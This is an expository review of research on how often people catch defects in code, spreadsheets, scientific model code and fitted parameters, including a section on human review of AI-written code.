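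The professionals found 49.8% of the faults on average and took 2.75 hours per program. They thought they had found 75%. Individual results ranged from none of the faults in a program to all of them, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

The professionals found the most faults by reading code, about 60%, which was 16 percentage points more than the average for the two kinds of testing. The students did no better by reading than by functional testing. Across all 74 participants, reading found 54% of the faults and functional testing found 55%. The programs contained no comments, which probably reduced the share of faults found by reading.

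People can miss a fault even when it is visible in a program's output. The testers' inputs made 68% of the faults visible, but the testers reported only 70% of those. Someone who checks a scientific model by looking at its curves could miss a fault in the same way.

The professionals' success also varied greatly from program to program:

| Program | Lines | Known faults | Average found | Detection rate |
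|---|---|---|---|---|
| List-processing routines | 147 | 7 | 5.2 | 75% |
| Text formatter | 169 | 9 | 4.2 | 47% |
| Bibliography database | 365 | 12 | 3.4 | 28% |

The longest program had the lowest rate. Its faults were also of different kinds, so length may not be the whole reason.

Some kinds of fault were much easier to find by reading than others. Across all participants, code readers found 71% of the computation faults, where a formula gives the wrong value, and 65% of the faults in setting starting values. They found 47% of the interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another, and 43% of the control faults, where the program takes the wrong branch. They found only 21% of the faults in the use of a data structure, though there were just three such faults. About one reader in six reported the spelling mistake in an error message that read "word to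 long".

The water tank's wrong divisor is a computation fault, so these figures are fairly encouraging for a reviewer who can compare it with the correct equation. Readers also found missing code about as often as wrong code (56% and 54%). Omissions are a common problem in formal statements too. The method may have helped readers find them in code, because comparing a description of the whole program with its specification shows what the program leaves out.

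Glenford Myers had got a lower figure in 1978 with a version of the same text formatter. His 59 participants, all software developers at IBM, found about a third of its 15 known faults on average, although those who tested the program had no time limit.

Code review today is usually quicker and less formal. di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, asked 28 people to review a change to a small arcade game written in Java. Twelve were professional developers and the others were graduate students. The change covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three seeded defects. Participants had already added three features to the game, so they knew the code, and they had no time limit. They spent about 14 minutes on the review. Together they found 37 of a possible 84 defects, or 44%, and raised seven false alarms.

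This works out at more than 400 lines an hour, compared with roughly 80 for Basili and Selby's professionals. The detection rates are similar, but the programs and defects differ too much to conclude that reviewing more slowly had no benefit.

The 44% also combines very different detection rates for the three defects. Only one of the 28 reviewers found the third defect, while reviewers found the other two in 36 of 56 possible cases (64%). The same reviewers would find almost none of the defects in a project whose typical mistakes resembled the third.

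As in the experiments on specifications, faults were probably more frequent than in ordinary work, which may have kept participants alert.

### What review records leave out

Companies hold far more data on code review than any experiment has produced, but their records contain only the defects that somebody found. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, faced this problem at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company. Over 18 months, a pool of 11 experienced developers carried out 88 inspections of a new compiler with about 55,000 lines of new code. In an inspection, reviewers read the code separately, meet to combine their findings, and give the list to the code's author for repair. The researchers wanted to know what share of the defects each inspection found, but could not measure it directly because nobody knew how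 many defects the code contained.

The researchers considered three ways to estimate the total number of defects. The first was to assume that all the code had the same number of defects per line, which is easy but inaccurate. The second was to track the code through testing and use. This would be more accurate, but the results would arrive long after the project had ended, and some defects might still not have surfaced. The third was to estimate the total from the overlap between reviewers' findings. They did not use this method because the Lucent reviewers often had no defects in common, which makes the calculation divide by zero.

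In another analysis of the same inspections, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) found that reviewers reported fewer true defects per inspection after the first three months, but just as many issues overall. The reviewers may have become worse at finding defects, or the programmers may have learned to avoid true defects but not the other things that reviewers objected to. A company that tracked only the number of defects found could not tell which had happened.

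In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified the defects that reviewers found in industrial and student code and concluded that 75% did not affect the software's visible function. Most of these concerned how easy the code was to understand and change. At Lucent, the compiler's developers raised more issues than the outside reviewers did, but a very high percentage of the developers' issues were about maintenance. Porter and colleagues suggest that the developers cared more about maintenance because they had written the compiler.

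These comments can make code easier to check later, but a long list of them is poor evidence that a reviewer has checked the mathematics. A reviewer of the tank model could ask for better variable names and still approve the division by the diameter. The 75% is a share of the defects reviewers found, so it doesn't show that they miss functional defects. Reviewers who found every functional defect would produce the same figure if they also found three times as many non-functional ones.

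### What changes the detection rate

At Lucent, who did the reviewing mattered a great deal. In a statistical model, three variables explained about half the variation in the number of defects found: the part of the compiler under review, the amount of code, and whether either of two particular developers was on the team. The researchers also varied the number of reviewers, the number of separate review sessions, and whether authors made repairs between sessions, but these explained much less. Some reviewers raised few issues of any kind, while others raised many that were rejected at the meeting.

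Reviewers who spent longer preparing tended to find more defects, but the correlation was only 0.26. Finding more defects may itself have lengthened preparation, because reviewers had to understand each defect and write it down.

Experience only weakly predicts how many faults a person will find. In Basili and Selby's experiment, years of professional experience had a correlation of 0.22 with the number of faults found. The most expert group of professionals found 5.0 faults per program, while the least expert group found 3.9.

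The code readers had a fair idea of how well they had done. Their estimates of the share of faults they had found correlated with the true share at 0.79, while the functional testers' estimates had no significant correlation. The code readers also judged their own performance better than people did in the experiments on specifications, who were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Working through a program piece by piece may make it easier to judge how much of it one has covered.

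Porter and colleagues concluded that better ways of finding defects would help more than reorganising inspections. Most reviewers read code without a set method or use a checklist of common mistakes, and everyone on the team has the same job. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer instead reads the document from the point of view of an assigned role, such as tester or designer. In an experiment with 18 practitioners, teams using this method found 58% of the defects on average, more than teams using checklists. They were reviewing design documents, so the advantage may not carry over to code.

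The evidence for the careful code reading that Basili and Selby taught is mixed. In William Hetzel's 1976 experiment with 39 students and professionals, those who used a similar reading method found fewer faults than those who tested the code. A later version of Basili and Selby's experiment, run twice with inexperienced students, found the three methods about equally effective. In Basili and Selby's experiment, reading did best among the NASA and Computer Sciences professionals even though they had mostly used functional testing before, so practice cannot explain that result. The method may benefit only experienced programmers, or it may have suited those particular programs.

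In *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), Spadini, Palomba and colleagues had 93 developers carry out more than 150 reviews. Reviewers who read a program's tests before its main code found more of the defects in the tests, but no more of those in the main code. They also raised fewer maintenance issues about the main code.

Many developers believe that small changes are easier to review. To test a related idea, di Biase and colleagues gave half of their participants a change as one pull request and the other half the same change as two, each with a single purpose. Those with one pull request found 20 defects and those with two found 17, a difference that was not significant. With 14 people in each group, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way, so splitting could still noticeably raise or lower the share of defects found. Splitting reduced false alarms from six to one. Both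 groups read the same 100 lines, so the experiment did not test the effect of increasing the amount of code from 100 lines to 1,000.

Inspection meetings probably find few additional defects. Porter and colleagues cite two estimates of the share of defects first found in the meeting, one of about 25% and another, from 50 design inspections in industry, of about 5%. In an experiment with graduate students, the share was close to the lower estimate, and this gain was offset by defects that reviewers had found on their own but failed to report at the meeting.

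### Adding more reviewers

An obvious remedy is to have more people read the same code. Suppose that each reviewer has a probability p of finding any given defect, and that the reviewers' successes are independent. One reviewer misses the defect with probability 1 − p, and all n reviewers miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The share of defects that at least one of them finds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

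If each reviewer independently finds 60% of the defects, two reviewers together miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% and find 84%. Three find 94%, and four find 97%.

Independence is a strong assumption. It requires that when one reviewer misses a defect, the next is no more likely than usual to miss it too. But some defects are hard for everyone. Suppose that a program has ten defects, and that each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of the six easy ones and a 15% chance of finding each of the four hard ones. A single reviewer still finds 60% on average, but additional reviewers help much less:

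| Reviewers | All defects equally hard | Six easy and four hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 79.1% |

The second reviewer mostly finds the easy defects again. Two reviewers miss 29.5% of the defects, nearly twice as many as the formula predicts. In general, the share that two equally good reviewers both miss is

(1 − p)² + v

where p is now the average probability of finding a defect and v is the variance of that probability from one defect to another. In the example v is 0.135, and 0.16 + 0.135 gives 0.295. The formula for independent reviewers is right only if v is zero, which means that every defect is equally hard to find.

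The three defects in di Biase and colleagues' experiment differed greatly in difficulty. The detection rate was 64% for two of them and 1 in 28 for the third. If the simple formula uses the overall rate of 44%, it predicts that five reviewers would find 95% of the defects. With the separate rates, the prediction falls to 72%. About 19 reviewers would be needed for an even chance of finding the third defect. One success in 28 attempts gives only a rough estimate of that defect's detection rate, but even if the true rate were three times as high, five reviewers would probably all miss it.

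Blind spots can also come from shared training or beliefs, as probably happened with the reviewers who accepted `HasSum`.

Reviewers can also find more defects than the formula predicts if they look for different things. Two people who each find 60% of the defects could in principle together find all of them, if each catches what the other misses. Perspective-based reading aims for this by giving reviewers different roles. Porter and colleagues suggest that many practitioners avoid dividing the work this way because they consider it too risky to lose the redundancy of having everyone look for everything.

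At Lucent, teams of four did not find significantly more defects than teams of two. If each reviewer found 30% of the defects independently, two would find 51% and four would find 76%, an increase of about half. Reviewers often found entirely different defects, which makes shared blind spots an unlikely explanation for the missing increase. People in larger teams may have read less carefully because they relied on the others. The number of defects also varied so widely between inspections that a real benefit could have gone undetected. A second reviewer was probably worth having, since inspections by one person found the fewest defects and the researchers stopped assigning them after seven.

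### Reviewing code written by AI

Reviewers increasingly read machine-generated code, and *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* gives some idea of how many defects they find in it. In that study, by Kaufman and Murali, programmers found 49% of the incorrect postconditions that a language model had written. That is close to the rates for human-written programs, but a postcondition is only a line or two long, so its reader doesn't have to follow hundreds of lines of code.

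*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that functional and stability bugs are the types mentioned most often in the earlier studies it reviews. These may not be the most common bugs, since researchers choose which ones to report. If they are, reviewers who comment mostly on readability will be concentrating on the wrong problems.

The evidence about how much reviewers now have to read is better. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, and the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

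The share of the company's pull requests that received at least one human review fell from 89% in early 2025 to 68%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company later had 310, so the number without any human review rose ninefold, from 11 to 99. Over the same period, the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Seeing a favourable automated review first may make human reviewers less careful.

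Approvals without comments roughly doubled and accounted for most of the added review load. Some may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the records don't distinguish these from approvals by people who barely looked. Other figures suggest that reviewers gave AI-written code at least some scrutiny. It received about 9% more human comments than other code after the company set its target, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

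*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports interviews with 24 developers who have heavy review loads. Review requests can outpace the time available, which can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Some companies have given up on human review altogether. The software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers think people must remain accountable and take part at every step.

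A company might try to settle this argument by counting reverts, the pull requests that undo an earlier change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level while all pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times theirs, so reverts fell by about a fifth as a share of the total. If people still noticed problems and undid changes as readily as before, this is evidence against a surge of obvious failures. That is reassuring for the company studied, because it was merging a lot of code that no person had reviewed.

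The revert rate can't show whether reviewers are finding the same share of defects as before. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes used to be faulty, reviewers caught 14 of them, and users noticed half of the other 6, leading to 3 reverts. Suppose that with AI, only 10 of every 100 changes are faulty, but hurried reviewers catch only 4. Again 6 get through and 3 lead to reverts. The revert rate is the same, although the detection rate has fallen from 70% to 40%.

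Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, particularly when an AI system can write the repair in minutes. Recent faults may not have been discovered yet. And somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, which is likely when a website crashes but much less likely when a simulated tank fills a little too slowly.

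## Do domain experts find mistakes in scientific model code?

A scientific model with a mistake usually still produces a believable curve. When the tank model's code mistakenly divides by the diameter, the modelled level peaks at 3.80 metres instead of 4.14, but it rises and falls just as smoothly. The model was built to find the peak, which nobody knows beforehand, so even an engineer who knows tanks well could accept either curve.

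Software testers call the difficulty of knowing what the correct output is the oracle problem. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, considers it probably the most serious obstacle to testing spreadsheets by running them. A separate calculation can provide an answer to compare against, but people make mistakes in those too. Many people just check whether the results seem reasonable. Panko found no evidence that this substantially reduces errors or, as its users often claim, catches the most serious ones.

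A person who knows the science may not be able to read the code. A hydraulic engineer knows that the level changes more slowly in a tank with a larger base, but may not recognise the line that computes this, and a programmer can read the line without knowing that it's wrong. *Avoiding and identifying errors in health technology assessment models* (Chilcott, Tappenden and colleagues, 2010) examined the models that public bodies use to decide which treatments to fund, and traced errors to a network of breakdowns in people's thinking. The researchers advised decision-makers not to outsource validation, because confidence in a model depends on the modeller and the client developing a shared understanding of it.

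No experiment appears to have measured what share of the mistakes domain experts find in scientific model code. The closest experiments used spreadsheets and medical papers.

### Planted errors in spreadsheets and papers

A spreadsheet is a small model whose formulas compute results from inputs, and its reviewers often know the business better than programming. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) asked 60 undergraduates in information systems to inspect a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors, and took steps to keep them from rushing. The students first worked alone and found 63% of the errors, then inspected the spreadsheet again in 20 groups of three and found 83%. Three people working independently at the individual rate would together find 95%, so group members probably missed some of the same errors or lost findings in discussion.

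Detection also depended on the kind of error. In *Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko (2000) reports that inspectors found close to 90% of errors only when these were typing mistakes or references to the wrong cell in short formulas. They found far fewer mistakes of logic, omissions, and slips in long formulas. In a spreadsheet, the tank's wrong divisor could be either a slip or a mistake of logic, because a modeller could produce the same short formula by clicking on the diameter's cell by accident or by believing that the diameter belongs there.

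*An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (Galletta, Abraham and colleagues, 1993) compared experts in the subject with experts in the tool. Participants found 56% of the errors on average, according to Panko's later summary. Certified public accountants found slightly more than MBA students did, but experienced spreadsheet users found no more than inexperienced ones. At least in accounting, then, knowing the subject helped slightly more than knowing the tool.

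Seeing a spreadsheet's formulas may matter less for finding errors than one would expect. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues gave 113 MBA students a one-page spreadsheet with eight planted errors, in one of five formats. Students who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the final numbers. Students with a printed copy found more errors than those with only a screen, but took longer. People may be able to recompute a suspicious total by hand when the spreadsheet is a single page. They can't do that with the solution of a differential equation, so a reviewer of a scientific model probably depends more on seeing the code.

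Real spreadsheets are also much larger than the ones in these experiments. Panko reports that when researchers asked 72 developers to pick one of their own models, the average had 6,000 cells. If 1% of those cells contained an error, which is at the low end of what careful audits have found, there would be 60 errors. At the experimental rates, one inspector would miss 22 of them and a group of three would miss 10. Inspectors would probably do worse, since most people's concentration would fade over thousands of cells.

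Experts reviewing medical papers found much smaller shares of the errors. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. In the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. Training some of the reviewers, in person or with a self-taught package, then made little difference, and the averages for the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, so even a reviewer well above the average found only four or five major errors. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

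The low rates may partly reflect the reviewers' role. They were advising an editor, so someone who had found two fatal flaws could recommend rejection without listing the rest. That can't fully explain the rates, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found even fewer errors. Fewer than 40% of them noticed that the study assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with over 60% of those who did recommend rejection.

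The papers described studies in prose and contained no model code, so they resemble the tank less than the spreadsheets do. But the reviewers' task was closer to that of a scientist who receives a finished model and has to say whether it is sound. The spreadsheet inspectors were told to look for errors cell by cell, which may be one reason they found about twice the share of the errors.

### Audits of models in use

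The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. Companies that want it to recommend a medicine submit an economic model of costs and benefits, and independent reviewers check the model for NICE. Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models*, read the public documents for all 41 such appraisals that NICE completed in 2017. Only two had no reported technical errors, while nineteen had one to four, sixteen had five to nine, and four had more than ten. Transcription errors and logic errors each made up 29% of the total, and computational errors made up 25%.

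Every model had gone through some kind of validation, so the companies' own checks had missed errors in at least 39 of 41 cases. The share of errors those checks missed is unknown, because the documents don't record what the companies fixed before submission. The documents also don't show how many errors NICE's reviewers missed. In eight appraisals the errors were notable enough to appear in NICE's final document, though NICE still recommended all eight medicines.

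Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues (2021) report a larger audit, in biology, in *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*. It covered 455 models from papers in 152 journals. Each model was a set of differential equations, like the tank model. Curators of BioModels, a public database, rebuilt the models by entering each paper's equations and parameter values into different software from that used in the paper. They then tried to reproduce at least one of the paper's main figures.

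| Result | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced from the paper alone | 233 | 51% |
| Reproduced after curators corrected the paper's mistakes | 40 | 9% |
| Reproduced with the authors' help | 13 | 3% |
| Not reproduced | 169 | 37% |

The mistakes that curators could correct included a minus sign instead of a plus sign where a substance was being produced, a missing term, 0.01 printed for 0.001, and micromoles confused with nanomoles, a thousandfold error. Peer reviewers had let all of these through. The curators needed about a week per model on average, far longer than most reviewers could spend on a paper.

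Many of these mistakes may have been only in the papers. An author could have misprinted an equation but used the right one in the code, and the published figure would then be correct. A mistake in both the equation and the code is more worrying for a safety case. A paper that printed the tank's equation with the diameter in it, and plotted the resulting curve, would count as fully reproducible.

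Hatton (1997), in *The T-Experiments*, came closer to testing whether experts can recognise faulty output. Oil exploration companies process seismic recordings with software they develop in secret from competitors. Hatton and a colleague obtained results from nine such packages, each with its own implementation of the same 14 published algorithms. All nine received the same data, and a 46-page document specified the exact settings. The packages agreed to about six significant figures after the first step, which only reads and reformats the data, but to only one by the end.

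The nine results could not all be right, but experienced geoscientists regarded them as equally legitimate pictures of the rock, even though the differences were plain to see and could have led a company to drill a $20 million well in the wrong place. Despite their expertise, the geoscientists could not tell which programs were faulty. Comparing the programs did reveal faults. When Hatton reported discrepancies to the developers of several packages, they found a fault each time, and correcting it made the discrepancy disappear. All of these faults had been there for some time, although every company had a quality system and a written testing policy.

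It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021) quotes the original study's estimate that disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. That rate may not apply elsewhere, because the programs are more than 30 years old and seismic recordings are unusually noisy, which makes a wrong result harder to recognise.

Some of the faults in scientific programs are programming errors unrelated to the science. In a parallel study, Hatton ran automatic checks on about 5 million lines of C and Fortran used in some 40 fields. In the Fortran programs, one in seven calls between parts of a program was inconsistent, for example because one part passed data in a form that the other wasn't written to handle. A domain expert would have little chance of noticing these inconsistencies.

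### Checks that don't require the right answer

Modellers can get around the oracle problem by testing things that must be true of any correct model, even when nobody knows the correct output. The tank shows what such tests can and can't expose:

| Check | Correct code | Code that divides by the diameter | Exposes the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of dh/dt | m/min | m²/min | Yes |
| Water balance during the surge | Stored volume rises by the net inflow | Net inflow is 1.80 m³, but stored volume rises by 1.42 m³ | Yes |
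| Steady inflow of 6 m³/min | Level settles at 6 m | Level settles at 6 m | No |
| Inflow of 6 m³/min, drain closed | Level rises 7.6 m per minute | Level rises 6 m per minute | Yes |
| Twice the diameter, drain closed | Tank fills a quarter as fast | Tank fills half as fast | Only if someone checks the amount |
| Independent rewrite | Peak of 4.14 m | Peak of 3.80 m | Yes |

Checking units takes little effort, and software can do it if the programmer attaches a unit to each quantity. The check catches the wrong kind of quantity but misses a wrong number that has the right units. If the code divided by the diameter squared and left out the factor π/4, the units would be right, but the level would still peak at 3.80 metres because this tank is 1 metre across.

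Water that flows in and doesn't flow out must still be in the tank, so a water balance would expose that version too, provided the reviewer calculates the stored volume from the tank's real dimensions. If the test uses the program's value for the area instead, the calculated gain will equal the 1.80 m³ that flowed in, and the check will miss the error. A balance also can't show whether the drain follows the right law. If the code made the outflow proportional to h² instead of h, the volumes would still balance.

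To test a limiting case, a reviewer sets an input to a value for which the answer is obvious. The reviewer has to choose the case with a possible mistake in mind. When the level in a tank is steady, inflow equals outflow and the base area drops out of the equation, so that test cannot reveal a wrong area. Closing the drain leaves only the inflow and the area in the equation, which makes it a good test of both.

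NICE's *Validation checklist* (2025) consists of 14 tests of this sort for economic models. One sets every cost input to zero and checks that total costs are £0. This would expose a cost typed into a formula as a fixed number, which is a common mistake. One survey of a mining company's spreadsheets, which Panko cites, found such numbers in about 30% of them. The test would miss a cost that the model counts twice, because the total would still be £0. Several other tests check only the direction of a change, such as whether a longer time horizon raises costs. Like the test of whether a wider tank fills more slowly, they can be passed by a model that gets the size of the change wrong.

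An independent rewrite can expose the widest range of mistakes, including ones that nobody thought to test for, but only to the extent that the second version is independent. If both programmers start from a written equation that already contains the diameter, they will agree on 3.80 metres. Hatton also warns that separately written programs can agree and still be wrong. Running the same model in a second simulation program is an even weaker check. *Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository* calls this kind of comparison "verification". It can reveal a fault in the simulation software but not in the equations, since both programs receive the same ones.

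### When an AI system writes the model

AI systems can now carry out many of these checks. In *Can Generative AI Automate Health Economic Model Verification?*, Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini judge the results of 13 tests from NICE's checklist on a model of asthma treatment. The asthma model passed 12. It failed the other because the user had not updated all the values for that test, and it passed once someone updated the rest. The asthma model had already passed NICE's own checks and contained no planted errors, so the trial doesn't show how many mistakes the tests would find.

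There is less evidence about people reviewing AI-written model code. For NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025), the company Estima Scientific had an AI system rebuild an economic model from one of NICE's guidelines. The system received an outline and a spreadsheet of inputs, and wrote about 1,500 lines of code in R, a language for statistics. A line-by-line human check found three errors, but the total number of errors is unknown.

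The rebuilt model's costs and health benefits differed from the original's by 23% with one of Anthropic's language models and 37% with another, both since superseded. Estima attributed most of the difference to assumptions and modelling choices rather than coding errors. A reviewer could therefore confirm that almost every line worked as intended and still approve a model with substantially different results. In this case, the overall conclusion about cost-effectiveness stayed the same.

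In a second test, Value Analytics Labs used its own AI tool to rebuild an American model of an Alzheimer's drug. In the rebuilt model, each additional year of life in full health cost $360,000, compared with $236,000 in the published model. NICE says the models probably used different basic costs for each age group. The company judged the rebuilt model fit for purpose and went on to adapt it for Britain, which was the main aim. In both tests, people noticed the discrepancy because they had an original to compare with, which they would not have for a new model.

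NICE's review of earlier research found 25 studies and articles on generative AI in health economic modelling, most of them brief conference abstracts by commercial authors. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured what share of mistakes domain scientists catch when they review AI-written simulation or analysis code. NICE's *HTA Lab projects* describes a pilot that could begin to fill this gap. One of the independent groups that critique companies' submissions will use its standard methods to review an AI-assisted submission. The pilot will examine error detection, among other things, but it could produce a detection rate only if someone planted errors in the submission first.

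## Can an expert see that a fitted parameter is wrong?

A reviewer who finds no fault in the model code still has to judge the numbers in it. Scientists can measure some parameters directly, such as the width of a tank. They usually estimate the rest by fitting. A program runs the model with many sets of values θ, scores each set by how far its output lies from the measurements, and keeps the set with the lowest score. A common score is

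χ²(θ) = Σ [(measured value − modelled value) / measurement error]²

A low score shows that the model can reproduce the measurements with these values. Other values might do just as well.

### Two parameter sets with the same curve

Take a larger tank than before, buried and without drawings, and suppose that nobody has metered its inflow. An engineer fills it from empty and records the level. The inflow q, the drain coefficient k and the base area A must all come from the fit. The fit could return (q, k, A) = (2, 1, 10) or (4, 2, 20), because either set turns the tank's equation, dh/dt = (q − kh)/A, into

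dh/dt = 0.2 − 0.1h

The level then follows the same curve and settles at 2 metres. But suppose that the operator adds a second inflow of 3 m³/min:

| | (2, 1, 10) | (4, 2, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Level settles at | 2 m | 2 m |
| Total inflow after the addition | 5 m³/min | 7 m³/min |
| Level now settles at | 5/1 = 5 m | 7/2 = 3.5 m |
| Stays below 4 m? | No | Yes |

If the first set is right but the fit returned the second, the checker would accept a proof that the level stays below 4 metres, even though the level in the real tank would exceed that limit.

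A reviewer cannot tell the two sets apart by inspecting the original fit, and a more accurate level gauge would not help. Multiplying all three values of the first set by any number c leaves the curve unchanged, but the level after the addition then settles at 2 + 3/c metres, so every c above 1.5 makes the tank look safe. The reviewer needs a different kind of measurement, but it can be rough. If someone measures A as 10 m², give or take 10%, then c lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The level would settle between 4.7 and 5.3 metres, which is too high throughout that range.

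### What an interval can hide

The tank's measured output depends only on the ratios q/A and k/A, so more precise data of the same kind cannot determine the individual parameters. *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models* (Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, 2009) calls such parameters structurally non-identifiable. A parameter is practically non-identifiable if the output does depend on its individual value but the data are too few or too noisy to give both an upper and a lower limit for it.

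As an example of the second problem, suppose the engineer knows that q is 2 and A is 10 but records only the first minute of filling. The level reaches 19.0 cm if k = 1, 18.1 cm if k = 2, and 20.0 cm if the drain is completely blocked (k = 0). The engineer can hardly tell these levels apart with a gauge accurate to 1 cm, but could easily do so after an hour, when they would be 2, 1 and 12 metres respectively.

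Raue and colleagues detect both problems with the profile likelihood. The analyst fixes one parameter at each of a range of values, refits all the others each time, and plots the best score as a curve. If the curve is flat, the parameter is structurally non-identifiable. In the tank example, fixing k at 2 makes the refit return q = 4 and A = 20, with the same score as before. If the curve rises past a set threshold on both sides, the parameter is identifiable, and the two crossing points are the ends of its confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data at a stated level of confidence. A curve that has a lowest point but levels off below the threshold on one side indicates a practically non-identifiable parameter.

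A quicker way to get an interval is to measure how sharply the score curves at the best fit and assume that it keeps rising as a parabola. Raue and colleagues compared the two methods on a model of a signalling pathway in cells, with seven parameters fitted to measurements of two quantities. Four parameters were structurally non-identifiable and one was practically so. These are the intervals for three of the seven, converted from logarithms:

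| Parameter | Interval from curvature | Interval from profile likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| p₁, identifiable | 1.4 to 3.0 | 1.3 to 3.2 |
| p₂, structurally non-identifiable | 10⁻³³ to 10³¹ | No limit on either side |
| p₃, practically non-identifiable | 0.07 to 1.4 | 0.07 to no upper limit |

Any reviewer would question the quick interval for p₂. The one for p₃ looks unremarkable, although the data put no upper limit on p₃. A plot of the fit would not have revealed this either, because the predicted measurements stayed within their error bars as p₃ varied, while the amounts of two unmeasured forms of a protein changed greatly in opposite directions.

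Raue and colleagues then worked out which new measurements would help most and simulated two of them, which made four of the five non-identifiable parameters identifiable. The original profiles took about a minute per parameter on a computer of the time, so a reviewer can reasonably ask for them with any fit of similar size, whether a person or a machine produced it.

The method assumes that the model describes the data adequately, and even an identifiable parameter can be wrong. In the first tank example, the profile would rise steeply on both sides of the wrong value, k = 1.2, because the tank did drain that fast with the second valve open. A reviewer could find the error by checking a record of the valve positions, but not by any analysis of the fit.

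### Should reviewers check values or predictions?

Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, advise modellers to concentrate on predictions. For 17 published models of biological systems, they calculated how much each model's behaviour changed when its parameters changed together in different combinations. All 17 were "sloppy", meaning that a few combinations strongly affected the model's behaviour and many hardly affected it. In all but one model, the least important combination had to change over a thousand times as far as the most important one to have the same effect.

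Good data only partly solve this problem. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated parameter uncertainties assuming that each model could fit the data perfectly and that there were 100 measurements per parameter, each with an error of 10%. In most of the models, many parameters would still be uncertain by more than 100%.

A model with wide parameter intervals can still make useful predictions. An earlier project fitted the 48 parameters of a cell-signalling model to 68 data points. Every parameter's 95% interval spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the model predicted how the cells would respond to interventions with useful precision, and experiments confirmed some of these predictions. The fit had constrained the combinations of parameters that the predictions depended on. Measuring parameters one by one can produce precise values for all but one parameter and still give imprecise predictions,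 because a single poorly known value often spoils them.

Checking each value separately is therefore a poor test of a model. In the tank example, the set (4, 2, 20) has three wrong values but correctly predicts the level under the original inflow. The set (2, 2, 10) has one wrong value and predicts a level of 1 metre instead of 2.

A better request is to calculate the quantity that matters for safety with every parameter set that fits about equally well. For the tank with the second inflow, the answers would start just above 2 metres and have no upper limit, so the reviewer would see that the data cannot support the guarantee. The advice to trust predictions also needs care, because a safety requirement often concerns rare conditions, such as a surge, that the measurements don't cover. The cell-signalling model shows that predictions for new conditions can be good, but someone has to check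 each one.

### Picking the real plot out of a lineup

Some wrong fits leave visible signs, which analysts usually look for in the residuals, the differences between the measured and fitted values. If the model is adequate, the residuals scatter evenly around zero. A curved pattern suggests that the equation lacks a term, and a fan shape suggests that the amount of scatter varies across the data.

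People also tend to see patterns in random scatter. *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) therefore proposed a protocol modelled on a police lineup. The viewer sees the real plot mixed in with others, typically 19, simulated from the fitted model, and picks the one that looks most different. If the model is right, the viewer has only a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot. The paper explicitly does not address identifiability. A lineup could not distinguish the two fits of the buried tank, because their residuals are identical.

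The lineup guards against a kind of false alarm that is easy to raise from a single plot. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the residuals of a correct model form a triangle, which looks like uneven scatter. The triangle appears only because most of the data points lie towards one end of the range. A standard statistical test also wrongly rejected the model. In a lineup, the simulated plots would have similar triangles, so the real one would not stand out.

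The largest comparison with conventional tests is by Li, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*. They recruited 443 people through Prolific, a website where members of the public take part in studies for pay, and collected 7,974 evaluations of 1,152 lineups. The main comparison used lineups that 11 people each had judged. Li and colleagues had planted a fault in the model behind every one, so the shares of lineups in which people or tests rejected the model are detection rates:

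| Planted fault | 11 people together | Test designed for that fault |
|---|---|---|
| The model omits a curve | 32% | 69% |
| The scatter is uneven | 56% | 76% |

The people found almost nothing that the tests had missed, except one case of uneven scatter. Their task was harder because nobody had told them which fault to look for, while each test was built to detect one kind. The test for curves, with its usual settings, was also much worse at detecting a curve with many bends.

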